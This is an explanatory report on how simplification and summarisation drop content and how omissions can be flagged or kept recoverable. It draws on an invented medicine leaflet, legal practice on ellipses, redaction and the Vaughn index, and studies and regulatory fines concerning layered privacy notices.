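# Keeping removed text recoverable: layered disclosure, omission flags and lists of what a rewriter cut

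## Shortening a text means deciding what matters

Text simplification rewrites a text in easier language, usually so that people without specialist training can follow it. Summarisation turns a long text into a short one. Plain-language editing, which many public bodies expect of their writers, does some of both. Human editors once did all of this work, and language models now do much of it. In this report, a *rewriter* is the person or AI system that produces the shorter or simpler version.

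Rewriters nearly always lose some content. Every loss rests on an *importance judgment*, a decision about which parts of a text may be dropped, made vaguer or moved out of immediate view. This judgment is easy to overlook, and the finished text doesn't record it. If readers were shown what was lost, could they and the original writers make that judgment themselves?

Shortening and simplifying a text can help its readers, and a reader who objects to every cut would give up that help. In *Low literacy and written drug information*, a study of how people with limited reading skills use medicine leaflets, most participants found the leaflets unfriendly to patients, and they generally agreed that an ideal one would fill a single A4 sheet. Simpler wording also modestly improves comprehension. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila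 and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial at Google with 4,563 people and 31 difficult texts. With the text still in front of them, readers of a machine-simplified version answered 48.2% of the comprehension questions correctly, against 44.3% for readers of the original. For biomedical articles the gap was 14.6 percentage points.

### Why content goes missing

Some shortening removes no information. The US government's *Plain Language Guide Series* gives the example "HUD and FAA issued a joint report", where "joint" can go because two agencies that issue one report have issued it jointly. But the same passage also advises, "Omit information that the audience doesn't need to know", which requires the writer to decide what the audience needs.

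Once a text has no unnecessary words left, shortening it further means cutting content. In *INFOLOSSQA*, Trienes, Joseph and colleagues (2024) call simplification "inherently lossy", even when professional editors do it, because the result normally has to be both simple and reasonably concise. These demands conflict. Explaining "emphysema" as a disease that damages the air sacs in the lungs takes about ten words, and if the text cannot grow, other words have to be cut.

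Trienes and colleagues distinguish two kinds of loss. A *deletion* is information in the original that is completely absent from the rewrite. An *oversimplification* is information still present but so vague that its original content is lost. Both occur in their example, a simplified medical abstract about arm exercise combined with electrical stimulation of the legs. The original reported an effect of "acute/chronic" exercise, meaning single and repeated sessions, and the deletion is that the simplified version omits both words. The oversimplification is that better function in the lining of the arm's main artery became better "arm function". A reader could easily conclude that the patients' arms grew stronger, which is not what the trial found.

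### A leaflet of twelve facts

An invented leaflet for a blood-pressure tablet makes the losses easy to count. It contains twelve facts, and a rewriter has reduced it to this:

> This tablet lowers your blood pressure. Take one every morning with water. It may make you dizzy. Get help if your face swells. Do not take it if you are pregnant.

| No. | Fact in the original leaflet | In the rewrite |
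|---|---|---|
| 1 | It lowers blood pressure | Kept |
| 2 | Take one tablet | Kept |
| 3 | Once a day | Kept |
| 4 | In the morning | Kept |
| 5 | With water | Kept |
| 6 | No potassium supplements | Deleted |
| 7 | Dizziness in the first week in about 1 in 10 people | Blurred: no period, no frequency |
| 8 | If the face swells, stop and get help | Blurred: no instruction to stop |
| 9 | Not in pregnancy | Kept |
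| 10 | Never double a missed dose | Deleted |
| 11 | Store below 25 °C | Deleted |
| 12 | Have a kidney test after two weeks | Deleted |

The rewrite keeps six facts (1 to 5 and 9), makes two vaguer (7 and 8), and omits four (6, 10, 11 and 12). Every sentence in it is true and it reads well, so a patient who has never seen the original has no reason to suspect that anything was lost.

A vague statement gives readers something to question, but a deletion may leave no trace. A patient who reads "It may make you dizzy" can ask how often and for how long, but nothing in the rewrite prompts a question about potassium. The scheme Trienes and colleagues use to record losses reflects this difference. It links each loss to a passage in the original and to the vague spot in the simplified text, though a deletion may have no such spot. Trienes and colleagues also note that lay readers have "unknown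 unknowns" because, unlike experts, they mostly don't know what a given kind of text should contain and so can't ask for it.

A patient with the full leaflet may still skip most of it. *Utility of patient information leaflet and perceived impact of its use*, a study from Saudi Arabia, concludes that many patients use the leaflet only partially. But these patients choose what to skip, and they can still find it on the leaflet if a question comes up in week two.

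### Who would miss which fact

Which of the four deletions is worst depends on the patient and the clinic. A man who already takes potassium for leg cramps needs fact 6 more than all the rest of the leaflet. A nurse on rotating night shifts, who loses track of her mornings, needs fact 10. A driver who keeps the box in his van in July needs the storage temperature, which looks like the safest cut to everyone else. A patient can do without fact 12 if the clinic books the kidney test, but if the patient has to book it, the test may never happen without that sentence.

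A doctor would probably rank potassium and the kidney test first and storage last, which is defensible but doesn't meet the van driver's needs.

There is some evidence that professionals and patients rank information about medicines differently. Berry, Michas and colleagues (1997), in *What do patients want to know about their medicines*, asked doctors to rate how important various kinds of information were in an explanation of a prescription. They then showed a large sample of people one of four explanations, based on either the doctors' ratings or what lay people in an earlier study had wanted to know, each with or without negative information such as side effects. People preferred the explanations based on the lay list, and they also preferred those without negative information. The second result is a reason to be careful about using preference to measure importance, because people may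 need to know about a side effect, such as a swollen face, even if they prefer a leaflet that omits it.

Patients also differ in what they want to know. In *Ask the patients*, Dickinson and Raynor (2003) drew on interviews with medicine users and found four recurring concerns: side effects, what the drug does, dos and don'ts, and how to take it. They stress that people want different information depending on when and why they ask. *Factors that Facilitate and Hinder the Comprehension of Patient Information Leaflets (PILs)*, a research review, cites work in which users cared more about benefits than about side effects.

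Similar disagreement appears outside medicine, so differences in people's bodies and circumstances cannot fully explain it. Resnick (1961), in *Part II. The reliability of people in selecting sentences*, found that people who picked the representative sentences of an article agreed poorly with one another and even with their own earlier picks. He suggested that an article may have many equally representative sets of sentences. Later work on scoring summaries assumed this variety. In Nenkova and Passonneau's Pyramid method, which *Artemis* (2020) describes, the weight of a piece of information is the number of human-written summaries that contain it, and the set of pieces grows as more people write summaries. If ten pharmacists shortened the blood-pressure leaflet, information about storage might appear in only one version, which would give it a low but nonzero weight of one.

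Language models are far steadier than people, though steadiness is not the same as being right. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 13 models summarised technical documents in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words. The researchers tracked which questions about each document a reader could still answer as the summaries shrank. The assumption is that the least important content goes first, so whatever survives at ten words ranks highest. They compared the resulting rankings by correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

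| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| A model's cutting, from one run to the next | 0.98 |
| A model's cutting and its own ratings of importance when asked | 0.33 |
| A model's cutting and human experts' ratings | 0.24 |
| Experts with one another, meeting transcripts | 0.60 |
| Experts with one another, clinical-trial abstracts | 0.46 |
| Experts with one another, astrophysics discussion sections | 0.16 |

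The second row shows why asking a rewriter what it treated as important can be unreliable. Three physicians each gave 5 out of 5 for importance to a question about a clinical trial's statistically significant results. The models rated it 4.0 when asked directly, but what they cut implied a rating of 2.5 on the same scale.

Ratings and cutting may agree better in current systems than these figures suggest, because all 13 models date from 2024 or earlier and the two agreed better in the stronger models. The experts rated questions but did not write summaries, and people may not cut the way they rate. Rath, Resnick and Savage found a similar pattern in *The formation of abstracts by the selection of sentences* (1961), which compared people with programs that picked sentences by word frequency. The programs hardly differed among themselves, the people differed a good deal, and the two groups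 agreed very little.

### Three responses to the loss

A rewriter who takes all this seriously can cut less, choose better, or keep the cuts reachable.

Google's approach is to cut less. In *Making complex text understandable*, Ardila and Kakarmath (2025) distinguish simplification from summarisation, which may drop information, and from explanation, which often adds it. They announced Simplify, a feature of the Google app for iOS that aims to keep every detail and change only the wording. To steer the system, Guidroz and colleagues had a second model break each original into single claims and assign penalty points: 2 for a missing claim, 1 for lost specificity and up to 4 for a falsehood. They set these weights by "subjective judgement". By these weights, the leaflet's four deletions add 8 penalty points and its two blurred facts add 2 more, if both count as lost specificity. The system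 divides the total by ten and subtracts it from a readability rating between 1 and 10. All the damage to the leaflet therefore lowers the score by 1.0, as much as losing one point of readability would. Restoring the potassium warning would recover 0.2, the same as restoring the storage temperature.

The scheme may work well enough for the short passages Google tuned it on, which average about 62 words. But setting the weights still means judging what matters, and these weights count all missing facts the same.

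Rewriting a text in smaller segments may also preserve more of its content. In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, medical experts judged the simplified hospital letters complete in 47 of 60 ratings when the model rewrote each letter whole, and in 55 of 60 when it rewrote one segment at a time (p = 0.055, so the difference could still be chance). But keeping more text can also make a document worse. *A comparative analysis of clinical quality and readability* compared Turkish and US leaflets for the same nerve-pain medicines. The Turkish leaflets contained about four times as much text and scored higher on clinical completeness but lower on general quality, which the study links to the burden of reading them.

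Writers and developers can keep cutting text but rank its contents better. A leaflet writer could start from patients' own questions, as Berry and colleagues did in half of their explanations. Developers can also train a model towards a desired pattern of edits. *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* (2025) reports that such training lowered one model's deletion rate from 72.4% to 53.3%, much closer to the 48.2% in the human-written versions used for comparison. But a model that deletes as much as a human editor may still delete different things. People may also disagree about which ranking is better. In *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting*, patient representatives preferred the AI versions of medical reports to those by human professionals, while both expert reviewers found the human versions more complete. A better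 ranking would surely spare many patients a bad cut, but the cramp sufferer, the nurse and the van driver would still all get the same one.

If readers can still reach what was cut, the rewriter doesn't have to rank importance correctly for everyone. Dickinson and Raynor asked for something like this in 2003, when they wanted drug information "at different levels of detail at different times". The general design is *layered disclosure*, which gives readers a short version first and keeps the full text available behind it. The *first layer* is the short version, which readers see before doing anything further. The *full text* is the unshortened original, or the longest version the reader can reach. The second half of that definition matters for medicines because a leaflet is itself a selection. According to *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*,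 writers turn regulatory and medical requirements into a "prioritized patient-facing structure", so someone has already judged what matters before any simplifier works on the leaflet. Removed content is *recoverable* if the reader can still reach it and read it in its original form.

A reader also needs a reason to look for what was removed. An *omission flag* is any sign shown with the shortened text that something has been left out, such as "This is a shortened version" at the foot of the blood-pressure rewrite. A *list of cuts* is an omission flag that names each thing removed or made vaguer. For this rewrite, it would name potassium supplements, missed doses, storage, the kidney test, how common the dizziness is and when it comes, and what else to do if the face swells. Because the list mentions potassium, it gives the man with leg cramps a specific reason to turn the page, while the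 bare flag gives him no more reason than any other reader.

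## Visible and recoverable are two different properties

A patient who reads "This is a shortened version" at the foot of the blood-pressure rewrite knows that something is missing, but that line doesn't give him the missing sentences. A link to the original leaflet does, but he has little reason to follow it if nothing suggests that the leaflet contains more.

A deletion is *visible* if a reader who has only the shortened text can tell that something is missing. A deletion can be visible without being recoverable, and recoverable without being visible:

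| | Reader can get it back | Reader cannot get it back |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader can tell** | An itemised list of cuts, linked to the original passages | A public record with passages blacked out |
| **Reader cannot tell** | A summary with an unmarked link to its source | A silent rewrite, with the original thrown away |

The man who takes potassium for his leg cramps would fare differently in each cell. If the pharmacy gives him the five-sentence rewrite and throws away the leaflet, he keeps taking potassium and never learns there was a warning. If he gets the old leaflet with a black bar over the warning, he can't read it, but he can phone and ask what it says. If the rewrite is on a web page where the drug's name links to the leaflet, he could reach the warning in one click but probably never will. If he also gets a list with the entry "potassium supplements" and a link to the passage,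 he has a reason to look and can read the warning.

Visibility sometimes leads to recovery, because a reader who knows text is missing can ask someone for it. Recoverability is less likely to lead to visibility, because an unmarked link helps only readers who already have some reason to look. Both properties come in degrees, which editors and lawyers have had to define in some detail.

### Ellipses and brackets

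Under the Government of Canada's writing guide, writers should put three dots wherever they drop words from a quotation. In its example, the sentence "Interviews, often disparaged for their judgmental subjectivity, have been more successful than alternative selection ..." loses the phrase between the commas. The guide allows this because the phrase describes interviews in general. Without the commas, it would have picked out one type of interview, and dropping it would have misrepresented the source. This test checks whether the remaining words keep their meaning, but not whether the missing words mattered. A job applicant might well want to know that people often think interviews subjective.

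Square brackets show other changes. They enclose words that the quoter has added, according to *ellipses*, a style page from NLR, a US national laboratory. Under the Canadian guide, legal writers should bracket even a changed capital letter. Dots inside brackets mean that the quoting author made the cut, according to The Chicago Manual of Style's *Manuscript Preparation, Copyediting, and Proofreading*, which helps when the original contains its own dots.

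An ellipsis shows where text was cut but gives little idea of how much, since three dots can replace two words or twenty. Some large cuts aren't marked at all. National Geographic's style manual, for example, tells writers not to mark the omission of sentences before and after a quoted passage, on the ground that few quotations are complete anyway. An ellipsis also doesn't help readers recover the missing text, so a careful quotation includes a citation that leads them to the source.

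A quotation can have both devices and still mislead. The Australian Government Style Manual's *Ellipses* warns against this with a bad example that says a report needs rewriting but omits the reason, which is that circumstances have changed. In a real case, a US Justice Department lawyer was reprimanded after quoting Justice Clarence Thomas as writing "we have never undertaken to define 'forthwith'", followed by an ellipsis and a statement that the word clearly means prompt action. According to the Minnesota Lawyers Professional Responsibility Board, the omitted words were "as it is used in the SAA", the Suits in Admiralty Act. Thomas was writing about one statute, but the cut made his remark apply to the word in general. The lawyer also left out his next sentence.

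The trial court found that she had "omitted directly relevant language" and formally reprimanded her. Judge Friedman affirmed the reprimand for the Federal Circuit in *Precision Specialty Metals, Inc. v. United States* (2003). Her ellipsis was in the right place and anyone could look up the opinion she quoted, but nothing on the page suggested that the missing words limited the sentence.

### Blacking out and whiting out

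Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. The agency may withhold material covered by any of nine exemptions, such as trade secrets or personal medical files, but must release whatever it can reasonably separate from that material. The statute, available on govinfo, requires the agency to mark on the released record how much it deleted and under which exemption. The agency must put these marks where it made the deletion, if technically feasible. Congress added the requirement to show the amount in 1996, and the requirement to show the exemption in 2007.

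The Justice Department's *Segregating and Marking Documents for Release* advises agencies to black text out and never to white it out, because white gaps make it hard to see how much is missing and from where. Both methods withhold the same words from the requester, so the choice of colour affects visibility but not recoverability.

The Act also permits some invisible cuts, because knowing that something was removed can be valuable even to someone who never sees it. An agency may omit the marks if they would themselves harm the interest that the exemption protects. The Justice Department gives the example of a live investigation and expects such cases to be rare. The Act goes further when the subject of a criminal investigation doesn't know about it and revealing that the records exist could interfere with it. The agency may then treat the records as outside the Act for as long as both conditions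 hold.

The agency still has the full record. A Justice Department guide to the 1974 amendments notes that they expressly allow a judge to inspect withheld records in private. The judge can therefore recover the redacted text even though the requester can't, so any claim that a deletion is recoverable has to specify who can recover it.

### The Vaughn index

A black bar with an exemption number beside it still leaves the requester poorly placed to challenge the removal, as Judge Wilkey (1973) explained in *Vaughn v. Rosen*. A law professor had asked for the government's evaluations of how its agencies managed their staff. The government refused, claiming three exemptions for the documents as a whole, and supported the claim with one official's affidavit that mostly just asserted that the exemptions applied. One exemption covered personal information, and the professor could hardly dispute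 that the documents contained any, because he had never read them.

The judge could read the documents privately, but they probably ran to hundreds of pages, and no opposing party would be there to point out weak claims. Wilkey also thought the procedure encouraged agencies to withhold too much. They lost very little by refusing, and the broader their claim, the more sorting they left to the court.

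In *Vaughn v. Rosen*, the D.C. Circuit stopped accepting general claims that documents were exempt from disclosure. It required the agency to divide a large document into manageable parts and to index each withheld part to the reason for withholding it. Lawyers call this a Vaughn index. The two sides could then set aside the parts they agreed on, and the judge could rule on the rest one at a time. The same court's *Founding Church of Scientology of Washington, D. C., Inc. v. Bell* later restated that the index must cover everything withheld in whole or in part and explain specifically which exemption applies.

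A Vaughn index is the closest thing in law to a list of cuts. It describes the withheld material without revealing it, and a judge with access to the material can check the description, so a requester can contest a deletion without being able to recover the text. FOIA Wiki's *Vaughn Indices* describes a simpler form that some agencies use in cases with thousands of redactions, in which they sort their reasons into coded categories and mark each deletion with a code.

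The comparison with rewriting is imperfect. A judge can test an agency's deletions against nine exemptions written into law, but no such standard exists for a rewriter who dropped the storage temperature because it seemed minor. An agency indexes its own deletions, and an AI rewriter may list its own cuts, but only the agency has to answer to a court.

### Bringing back the rest of a statement

Jurors can't look up the rest of a document themselves. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 106 (U.S. Courts print, as amended to December 2024), if one party introduces part of a statement, the opposing party may require the introduction "at that time" of any other part that in fairness belongs with it.

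Capra, Saltzburg and Arguello (2023), in *Evidence*, reprint the rule-makers' example. A murder defendant says in one statement that he owned the weapon but sold it months before the killing. If the prosecution introduces only the first half, the jury will think he admitted owning it at the time of the crime. Since a 2023 amendment, the prosecution can no longer keep the second half out by calling it hearsay (roughly, an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts). The amendment also extended the rule to unrecorded speech.

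The timing matters because a correction later in the trial may not undo the first impression. *§ 29.02 Rationale* calls this point the key to the rule. A list of cuts on a separate page does not have this timing advantage.

The rule is also narrow. According to the rule-makers' note, it applies only when a party has created a misimpression that the missing part corrects. It is not enough for the missing part to be relevant and contradict the other side. In the blood-pressure leaflet, "Get help if your face swells" arguably misleads by suggesting that the patient need do nothing else, so there is a good case for restoring the instruction to stop the tablets. But nothing in the rewrite implies that potassium is safe, so a strict reader of the rule might leave out the potassium warning, even though it is the most important sentence in the leaflet for one patient.

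Under Rule 1006, a party may prove the content of bulky records with a summary, but must make the originals or copies available to the other parties at a reasonable time and place. The party doesn't have to list what the summary omits. The omitted material is therefore recoverable, but opponents have to find the omissions themselves, which they have lawyers and a motive to do.

### Dead links, unreadable originals and "details omitted"

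A link can stop working after the reader has come to rely on it. If the pharmacy's list of cuts links to the manufacturer's leaflet and the manufacturer moves the page, the deletions are still visible but no longer recoverable, and the rewrite is now in the same cell as the blacked-out record. The harm depends on how much the list says. The entry "potassium supplements" still gives the man with cramps something to ask a pharmacist about, while a bare flag with a dead link gives him almost nothing. A link that works but now opens a revised leaflet may be worse, because the reader has no sign that the passage has changed since the rewriter cut it.

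An original that the reader can't understand is harder to classify. Someone who reads the simplified abstract about arm exercise can follow a link and find the words "acute/chronic", but they probably chose the simplified version because the original was too hard. It seems best to count such content as recoverable, since the reader can reach the words, and to treat understanding as a separate condition. Otherwise the same leaflet page would count as recoverable for a nurse but lost for a neighbour with no medical training. Keeping better copies wouldn't help the neighbour understand the page, but a clearer list of cuts could, for instance by describing this one as "whether the effect came from single sessions or repeated ones".

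A flag that reads only "details omitted" shows that something was removed, but the word "details" also conveys the remover's judgment that the missing material is minor. Legal citation has a similar case. Quotations of quotations fill up with brackets, ellipses and nested quotation marks, and *Cleaning Up Quotations* proposed that lawyers remove all this and write "(cleaned up)" instead. By the paper's definition, the label also signals that "none of it matters" for understanding the quotation or weighing it.

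*Twenty-Second Edition Information*, from the Bluebook, the standard US guide to legal citation, announces a similar label, "(citation modified)". *Cleaned Up Quoted Quotes and The Bluebook* reports that the guide rejected the older wording because it lacked "a definite meaning in practice". The new label is optional and covers only changes made for readability, according to the Arizona State Law Journal, and it can replace specific notes such as "footnote omitted". There is a good case for it, since the clutter wastes judges' time and the full opinion is usually easy to find. But the label doesn't show where text was removed, unlike the three dots in the "forthwith" dispute. A reader has to trust that whoever used it removed only clutter, or else look up the case.

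### Who decides, who can object, who takes the blame

The claim that visible deletion "shifts the importance judgment" could mean that someone else makes the decision, can contest it, or bears the blame when it turns out badly. Any of these can happen without the others.

If the man with cramps reads the list, opens the passage and stops taking potassium, he has decided for himself that the warning matters. If the manufacturer, as the leaflet's author, reads the list, contests the cut and persuades the pharmacy to restore the warning, every later patient benefits without having read any list. If nobody reads the list and the man falls ill, the pharmacy replies that the list was there all along. It then blames the patient for the consequences, although only the rewriter judged what matters.

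The legal arrangements divide these roles in different ways:

| Arrangement | Who decides what appears | Who can contest it | Who bears the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsis in a legal brief | The quoting lawyer | The opponent or the judge | The quoting lawyer |
| Redaction with a Vaughn index | The agency, then the court | The requester | Officials whom the agency must name when it refuses |
| Partial statement under Rule 106 | The party that offers it, then the judge | The adverse party | The offering party, which loses its hearsay objection |
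| Leaflet with a list of cuts | The rewriter | Patient or manufacturer, if someone takes complaints | Unsettled |

In all three legal arrangements, the blame stays with whoever made the cut. The court reprimanded the lawyer even though anyone could look up the opinion she quoted. By the same reasoning, a pharmacy's list of cuts arguably shouldn't shift the blame to a patient.

### The argument for visible deletion

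The claim that visible deletion returns the importance judgment to readers and authors needs five premises:

1. The removed content still exists, and the reader or author can reach it.
2. The record of cuts is complete enough to include the ones that matter to them.
3. They look at it.
4. They can tell from it what matters to them.
5. They can act on what they find.

The grid covers only part of this. Recoverability is premise 1, which fails for the blacked-out record and the dead link. Visibility only partly establishes premise 2. The flag "details omitted" is visible but doesn't help the man with cramps. A list that names storage and missed doses but leaves out potassium doesn't help him either, and it may do more harm than a bare flag, because he could reasonably conclude that the leaflet contained nothing about potassium.

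Premise 3 is about behaviour, which no design can guarantee. Premise 4 fails when the original is unreadable, or when a patient doesn't realise that an entry such as "monitoring requirements" means a kidney test she has to book. On premise 5, the van driver can act on the storage temperature by taking the box indoors, but a manufacturer who finds a bad cut can do little unless the rewriter accepts corrections.

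The argument works only if all five premises hold for the same person and the same cut, so it can fail more often than any single premise does. If each premise held four times in five, independently of the others, all five would hold about 33% of the time. Real failures won't be independent (a patient who bothers to look probably also knows what she is looking for), so the true figure could be much higher, though no higher than the rate for the premise that holds least often.

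Even when every premise holds, the rewriter still chooses what goes into the first layer. The reader can overrule that choice for herself, but only afterward and by reading more.

The five premises also matter more for some of the three meanings of "shifting" than for others. For readers to make the decision themselves, all five must hold for each reader. Contesting a cut takes fewer people, since one attentive pharmacist or manufacturer can get a warning restored for everybody. A pharmacy that wants to pass on the blame needs little more than a list it can point to, whether or not anyone has read it.

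## Layered privacy notices

A privacy policy is a company's account of what it does with personal data. Few people read one through. Privacy Patterns' *Layered Policy Design* repeats an estimate that the average user would need 76 working days a year to read every policy they come across. A layered privacy notice applies layered disclosure to such a policy, with the full text behind a link. The first of the five premises therefore holds almost by design, which makes these notices a good test of how much it achieves on its own.

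### How the layers fit together

The law firm Hunton & Williams popularised the format, according to *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats* by McDonald, Reeder and colleagues. In the firm's template, the first layer is one screen of text with a link to the full policy. Every company uses the same headings but writes its own text under them.

Suppose an online pharmacy adopts the template. Under a heading about how it uses personal information, it writes "to deliver your orders and tell you about offers". It mentions only in its full policy that it may announce offers by telephone. The short version is true, and it gives a customer who hates sales calls no reason to look further. The pharmacy has to write something about uses under the heading but doesn't have to mention the telephone, so it still decides what is important enough to include.

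Some notices add a middle layer. Privacy Patterns describes a short notice that highlights practices people might not expect, then a longer policy in sections, then the complete legal text. If the company updates only one version, it may contradict the others.

By 2005, Microsoft's MSN, Procter & Gamble, IBM and JP Morgan all had layered policies. The information commissioner Richard Thomas called for layered policies after research in which nearly 75% of participants said they would read privacy policies if they were better designed, though such answers are weak evidence of what people actually do. Australia's Privacy Commissioner released a layered policy in 2006 as a model for other agencies. In the EU, the Article 29 Working Party, a joint body of the national data protection regulators, had backed layered notices in a 2004 opinion.

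The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2018), Hunton & Williams' policy centre, still supported layered notices more than a decade later. In its comments on new EU guidelines, it welcomed layering as a way to reconcile user-centred transparency with full legal disclosure.

### What has to come first

In those guidelines, the Working Party interpreted the transparency rules in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law since May 2018. The GDPR lists what a company must tell people, including why it uses their data, who receives the data and how long the company keeps it. The company must also be concise. The Working Party conceded that there is a tension between completeness and brevity. It recommended layered notices for websites, partly to avoid "information fatigue".

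The Working Party also said the first layer should contain the purposes for which the company uses the data, the company's identity and a description of people's rights. It should also describe the use of the data that has the most impact on the person and any use that could surprise them. A company shouldn't leave either of these to a lower layer, which most people probably don't read. The Working Party based this on the principle of fairness, and wanted people to be able to understand the consequences for them from the first layer alone.

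The rule partly settles which information counts as important. The pharmacy could otherwise treat sales calls as a detail, but now it has to consider whether they would surprise its customers, and a regulator may disagree with its answer. The rule ranks information only for display, because in the Working Party's view everything on the GDPR's list is equally important and the company must provide all of it somewhere.

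Much still depends on the company, which initially decides what has the most impact and what would surprise people. The Working Party suggested testing notices on users before publishing them, which may be the only way to find out what surprises them. But such tests mostly pick up what surprises many people. If a similar rule applied to the blood-pressure leaflet, it would probably restore the potassium warning, since few patients expect a tablet to interact with a supplement. It would probably leave the storage temperature in a lower layer, because most boxes are never kept in a hot van in summer.

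The Working Party also said that the first layer should give a clear overview of what further information exists and where to find it, which would make it a fairly specific omission flag. The layers should not conflict, and the company should also offer the entire text in one place. Layering does not just mean nested pages that take several clicks to get through, the Working Party added. These recommendations are guidance on complying with the GDPR, which is the binding text.

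### What 749 readers could find

McDonald and colleagues tested layered notices between August and December 2008, before the GDPR. They recruited 749 people through craigslist advertisements and personal networks, offering a lottery for $75 gift certificates. Each participant saw one privacy policy, with the company's name changed to "Acme", and answered questions about it.

The policies came from Disney, Microsoft, Nextag, IBM, Walmart and O'Reilly. The researchers used each one in its ordinary prose and as a standardised report from Privacy Finder, a tool that turns a company's machine-readable privacy codes into fixed sentences. Only Microsoft and IBM had layered notices, so the researchers wrote a third for O'Reilly from the Center's instructions. That made 15 versions, with about 50 readers each.

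Participants answered four scored questions. Does the site use cookies? Does the company link to a web form for leaving its marketing email list? May it share your email address with a company that might send you marketing? May it use your phone number for telemarketing? They could answer yes, no or "does not say", so random guessing would score 33%.

The question about telemarketing was the hardest. Readers of layered notices answered it correctly 28% of the time, compared with 39% for ordinary prose and 61% for the standardised report. The question about cookies was the easiest, but readers of layered notices scored 78%, compared with an average of 91% across all formats. Scores on the question about email sharing did not differ significantly between formats.

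The averages for prose and for the standardised report cover six companies, and those for layered notices cover three. It is fairer to compare the three companies that have all three formats:

| Question | Company | Prose | Standardised report | Layered notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies | Microsoft | 96% | 98% | 86% |
| Cookies | IBM | 86% | 91% | 69% |
| Cookies | O'Reilly | 100% | 94% | 80% |
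| Opt-out link | Microsoft | 33% | 91% | 18% |
| Opt-out link | IBM | 29% | 71% | 19% |
| Opt-out link | O'Reilly | 93% | 79% | 92% |
| Telemarketing | Microsoft | 41% | 67% | 16% |
| Telemarketing | IBM | 42% | 82% | 33% |
| Telemarketing | O'Reilly | 26% | 55% | 34% |

Weighting each version by its number of readers gives telemarketing scores for these companies of 28% for layered notices, about 35% for prose and about 67% for the standardised report. Layering still comes last, but it is closer to prose than in the published averages, and for O'Reilly it scored higher than prose.

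The opt-out question produced the widest spread, from 18% for Microsoft's layered notice to 92% for O'Reilly's. Both notices had the opt-out link on the first screen, so the link's label mattered more here than the layer it was in. O'Reilly's notice explained how to opt out. Microsoft's referred readers to the full statement for more information, "Or use our Web form", and they had to click "Web form" to find out what the form was for. Microsoft's full prose policy had no such link, so a reader who went on to it would have come away with the wrong answer.

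Readers didn't seem to notice that the layered notices served them worse. With layered notices, they answered the telemarketing question in 5.7 minutes on average, against 8.2 with prose, and the opt-out question in 4.0 minutes, against 5.4. On a seven-point scale for whether the policy was easier to understand than most, they gave layered notices 4.8 and the other formats 4.4. The researchers report this difference as a finding, though it just misses their own threshold for significance (p = .051). Readers' confidence in their own understanding did not differ significantly between formats.

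### Did readers stop at the first screen?

McDonald and colleagues concluded that readers mostly did not go on to the full policy when the first layer lacked the answer. They inferred this from readers' wrong answers and report no click data. Later experiments have looked more directly at whether people open and read policies.

Some of the evidence fits their explanation well. IBM's first layer mentioned cookies only in a remark that readers could turn them off in their browser. The full policy stated that the site used them, yet only 69% of people given the layered notice answered correctly, compared with 86% of those given the prose version. Microsoft's 16% on telemarketing is about half of what guessing would produce, so readers must have been drawn towards a wrong answer. The most likely one is "Does not say", which would accurately describe a first screen that doesn't mention phone calls,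 but not the full policy.

The answer "does not say" also complicates the headline result. The researchers acknowledge that it was arguably right for some of the full policies too, because those policies disclosed telemarketing so vaguely. When they counted it as correct, the difference between formats on telemarketing was no longer statistically significant. The result for the opt-out link did not depend on this scoring choice.

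Nearly six minutes is a long time to spend on one screen. Perhaps people reread it or stepped away, but some may well have opened the full policy and failed to find the answer there.

Prose readers, who had the full text of these three companies' policies in front of them, got the telemarketing question right about 35% of the time, hardly better than guessing. If every layered reader had clicked through and then done as well as the prose readers, accuracy would have risen by about seven percentage points. So on this question the third premise (people look) may have failed, but the fourth (they can tell what matters to them) would have failed even if everyone had looked. IBM's policy, for example, stated only that the company might use people's information "for marketing purposes" and did not mention telephones.

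The standardised report had an advantage unrelated to its wording, because the researchers displayed all of it on one flat page. In normal use, Privacy Finder also puts the main points at the top and hides details behind links. The researchers chose the flat page because earlier testing had shown that people rarely expanded those details. The 61% is therefore the score for a fully expanded report, and a version with its details hidden might have done worse. The earlier testing also supports the researchers' view that people don't click through.

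The study also has limits. It tested three layered notices, one of which no company had ever used, on web users recruited online in 2008. Each person saw a single policy, so the study could not show whether standard headings become more useful once readers know where to look. However, the participants had specific questions to answer and a chance to win a prize, so people who see a privacy notice while buying something are unlikely to try harder than these participants did.

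### Google and WhatsApp

Regulators have since fined two companies whose notices spread information over several levels or documents. The first case concerned people who create a Google account on an Android phone, and began in May 2018 with complaints from two associations, None of Your Business and La Quadrature du Net. The French data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined Google €50 million in its *Délibération n°SAN-2019-001 du 21 janvier 2019* (2019). The fine also covered a second breach, because the CNIL found that Google had no valid consent for personalised advertising.

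Google appealed, arguing that its layered notice followed the European regulators' own recommendations. It said that a first level presented the scope and main purposes of its data use, and that links led to fuller information. The Council of State (2020), France's highest administrative court, rejected the argument and upheld the fine.

The court thought the first level was too general, given how much data Google collects and how intrusive that data is. It also noted that to learn everything relevant about personalised advertising, a user had to take three actions from the first level, return to the start and take two more. Full information on location tracking took six actions. The link to the page on how long Google keeps data was on the sixty-eighth page of a document. Users who reached that page learned that Google might keep some data "for long periods for specific reasons", but not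 which data or what reasons.

A determined user could recover the advertising information in five actions, but the court held that this was not accessible enough. So under EU data protection law, providing a path to the text is insufficient if that path is long and indirect. The missing reasons for keeping data, by contrast, could not be recovered at all, because Google did not give them at any level of its notices.

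The central objection in *The CNIL's restricted committee imposes a financial penalty of 50 Million euros*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board (the Working Party's successor), is that Google scattered essential information across several documents. The law firm Fieldfisher remarked that even privacy practitioners would struggle to find it.

In the larger WhatsApp case, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined the company €225 million in August 2021 and ordered it to change its notices (*Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd*, 2021). The inquiry covered what WhatsApp told users and non-users about their data, including what it shared with other Facebook companies. Eight other data protection authorities objected to the draft decision, and the European Data Protection Board then instructed the Irish regulator to increase its proposed fine.

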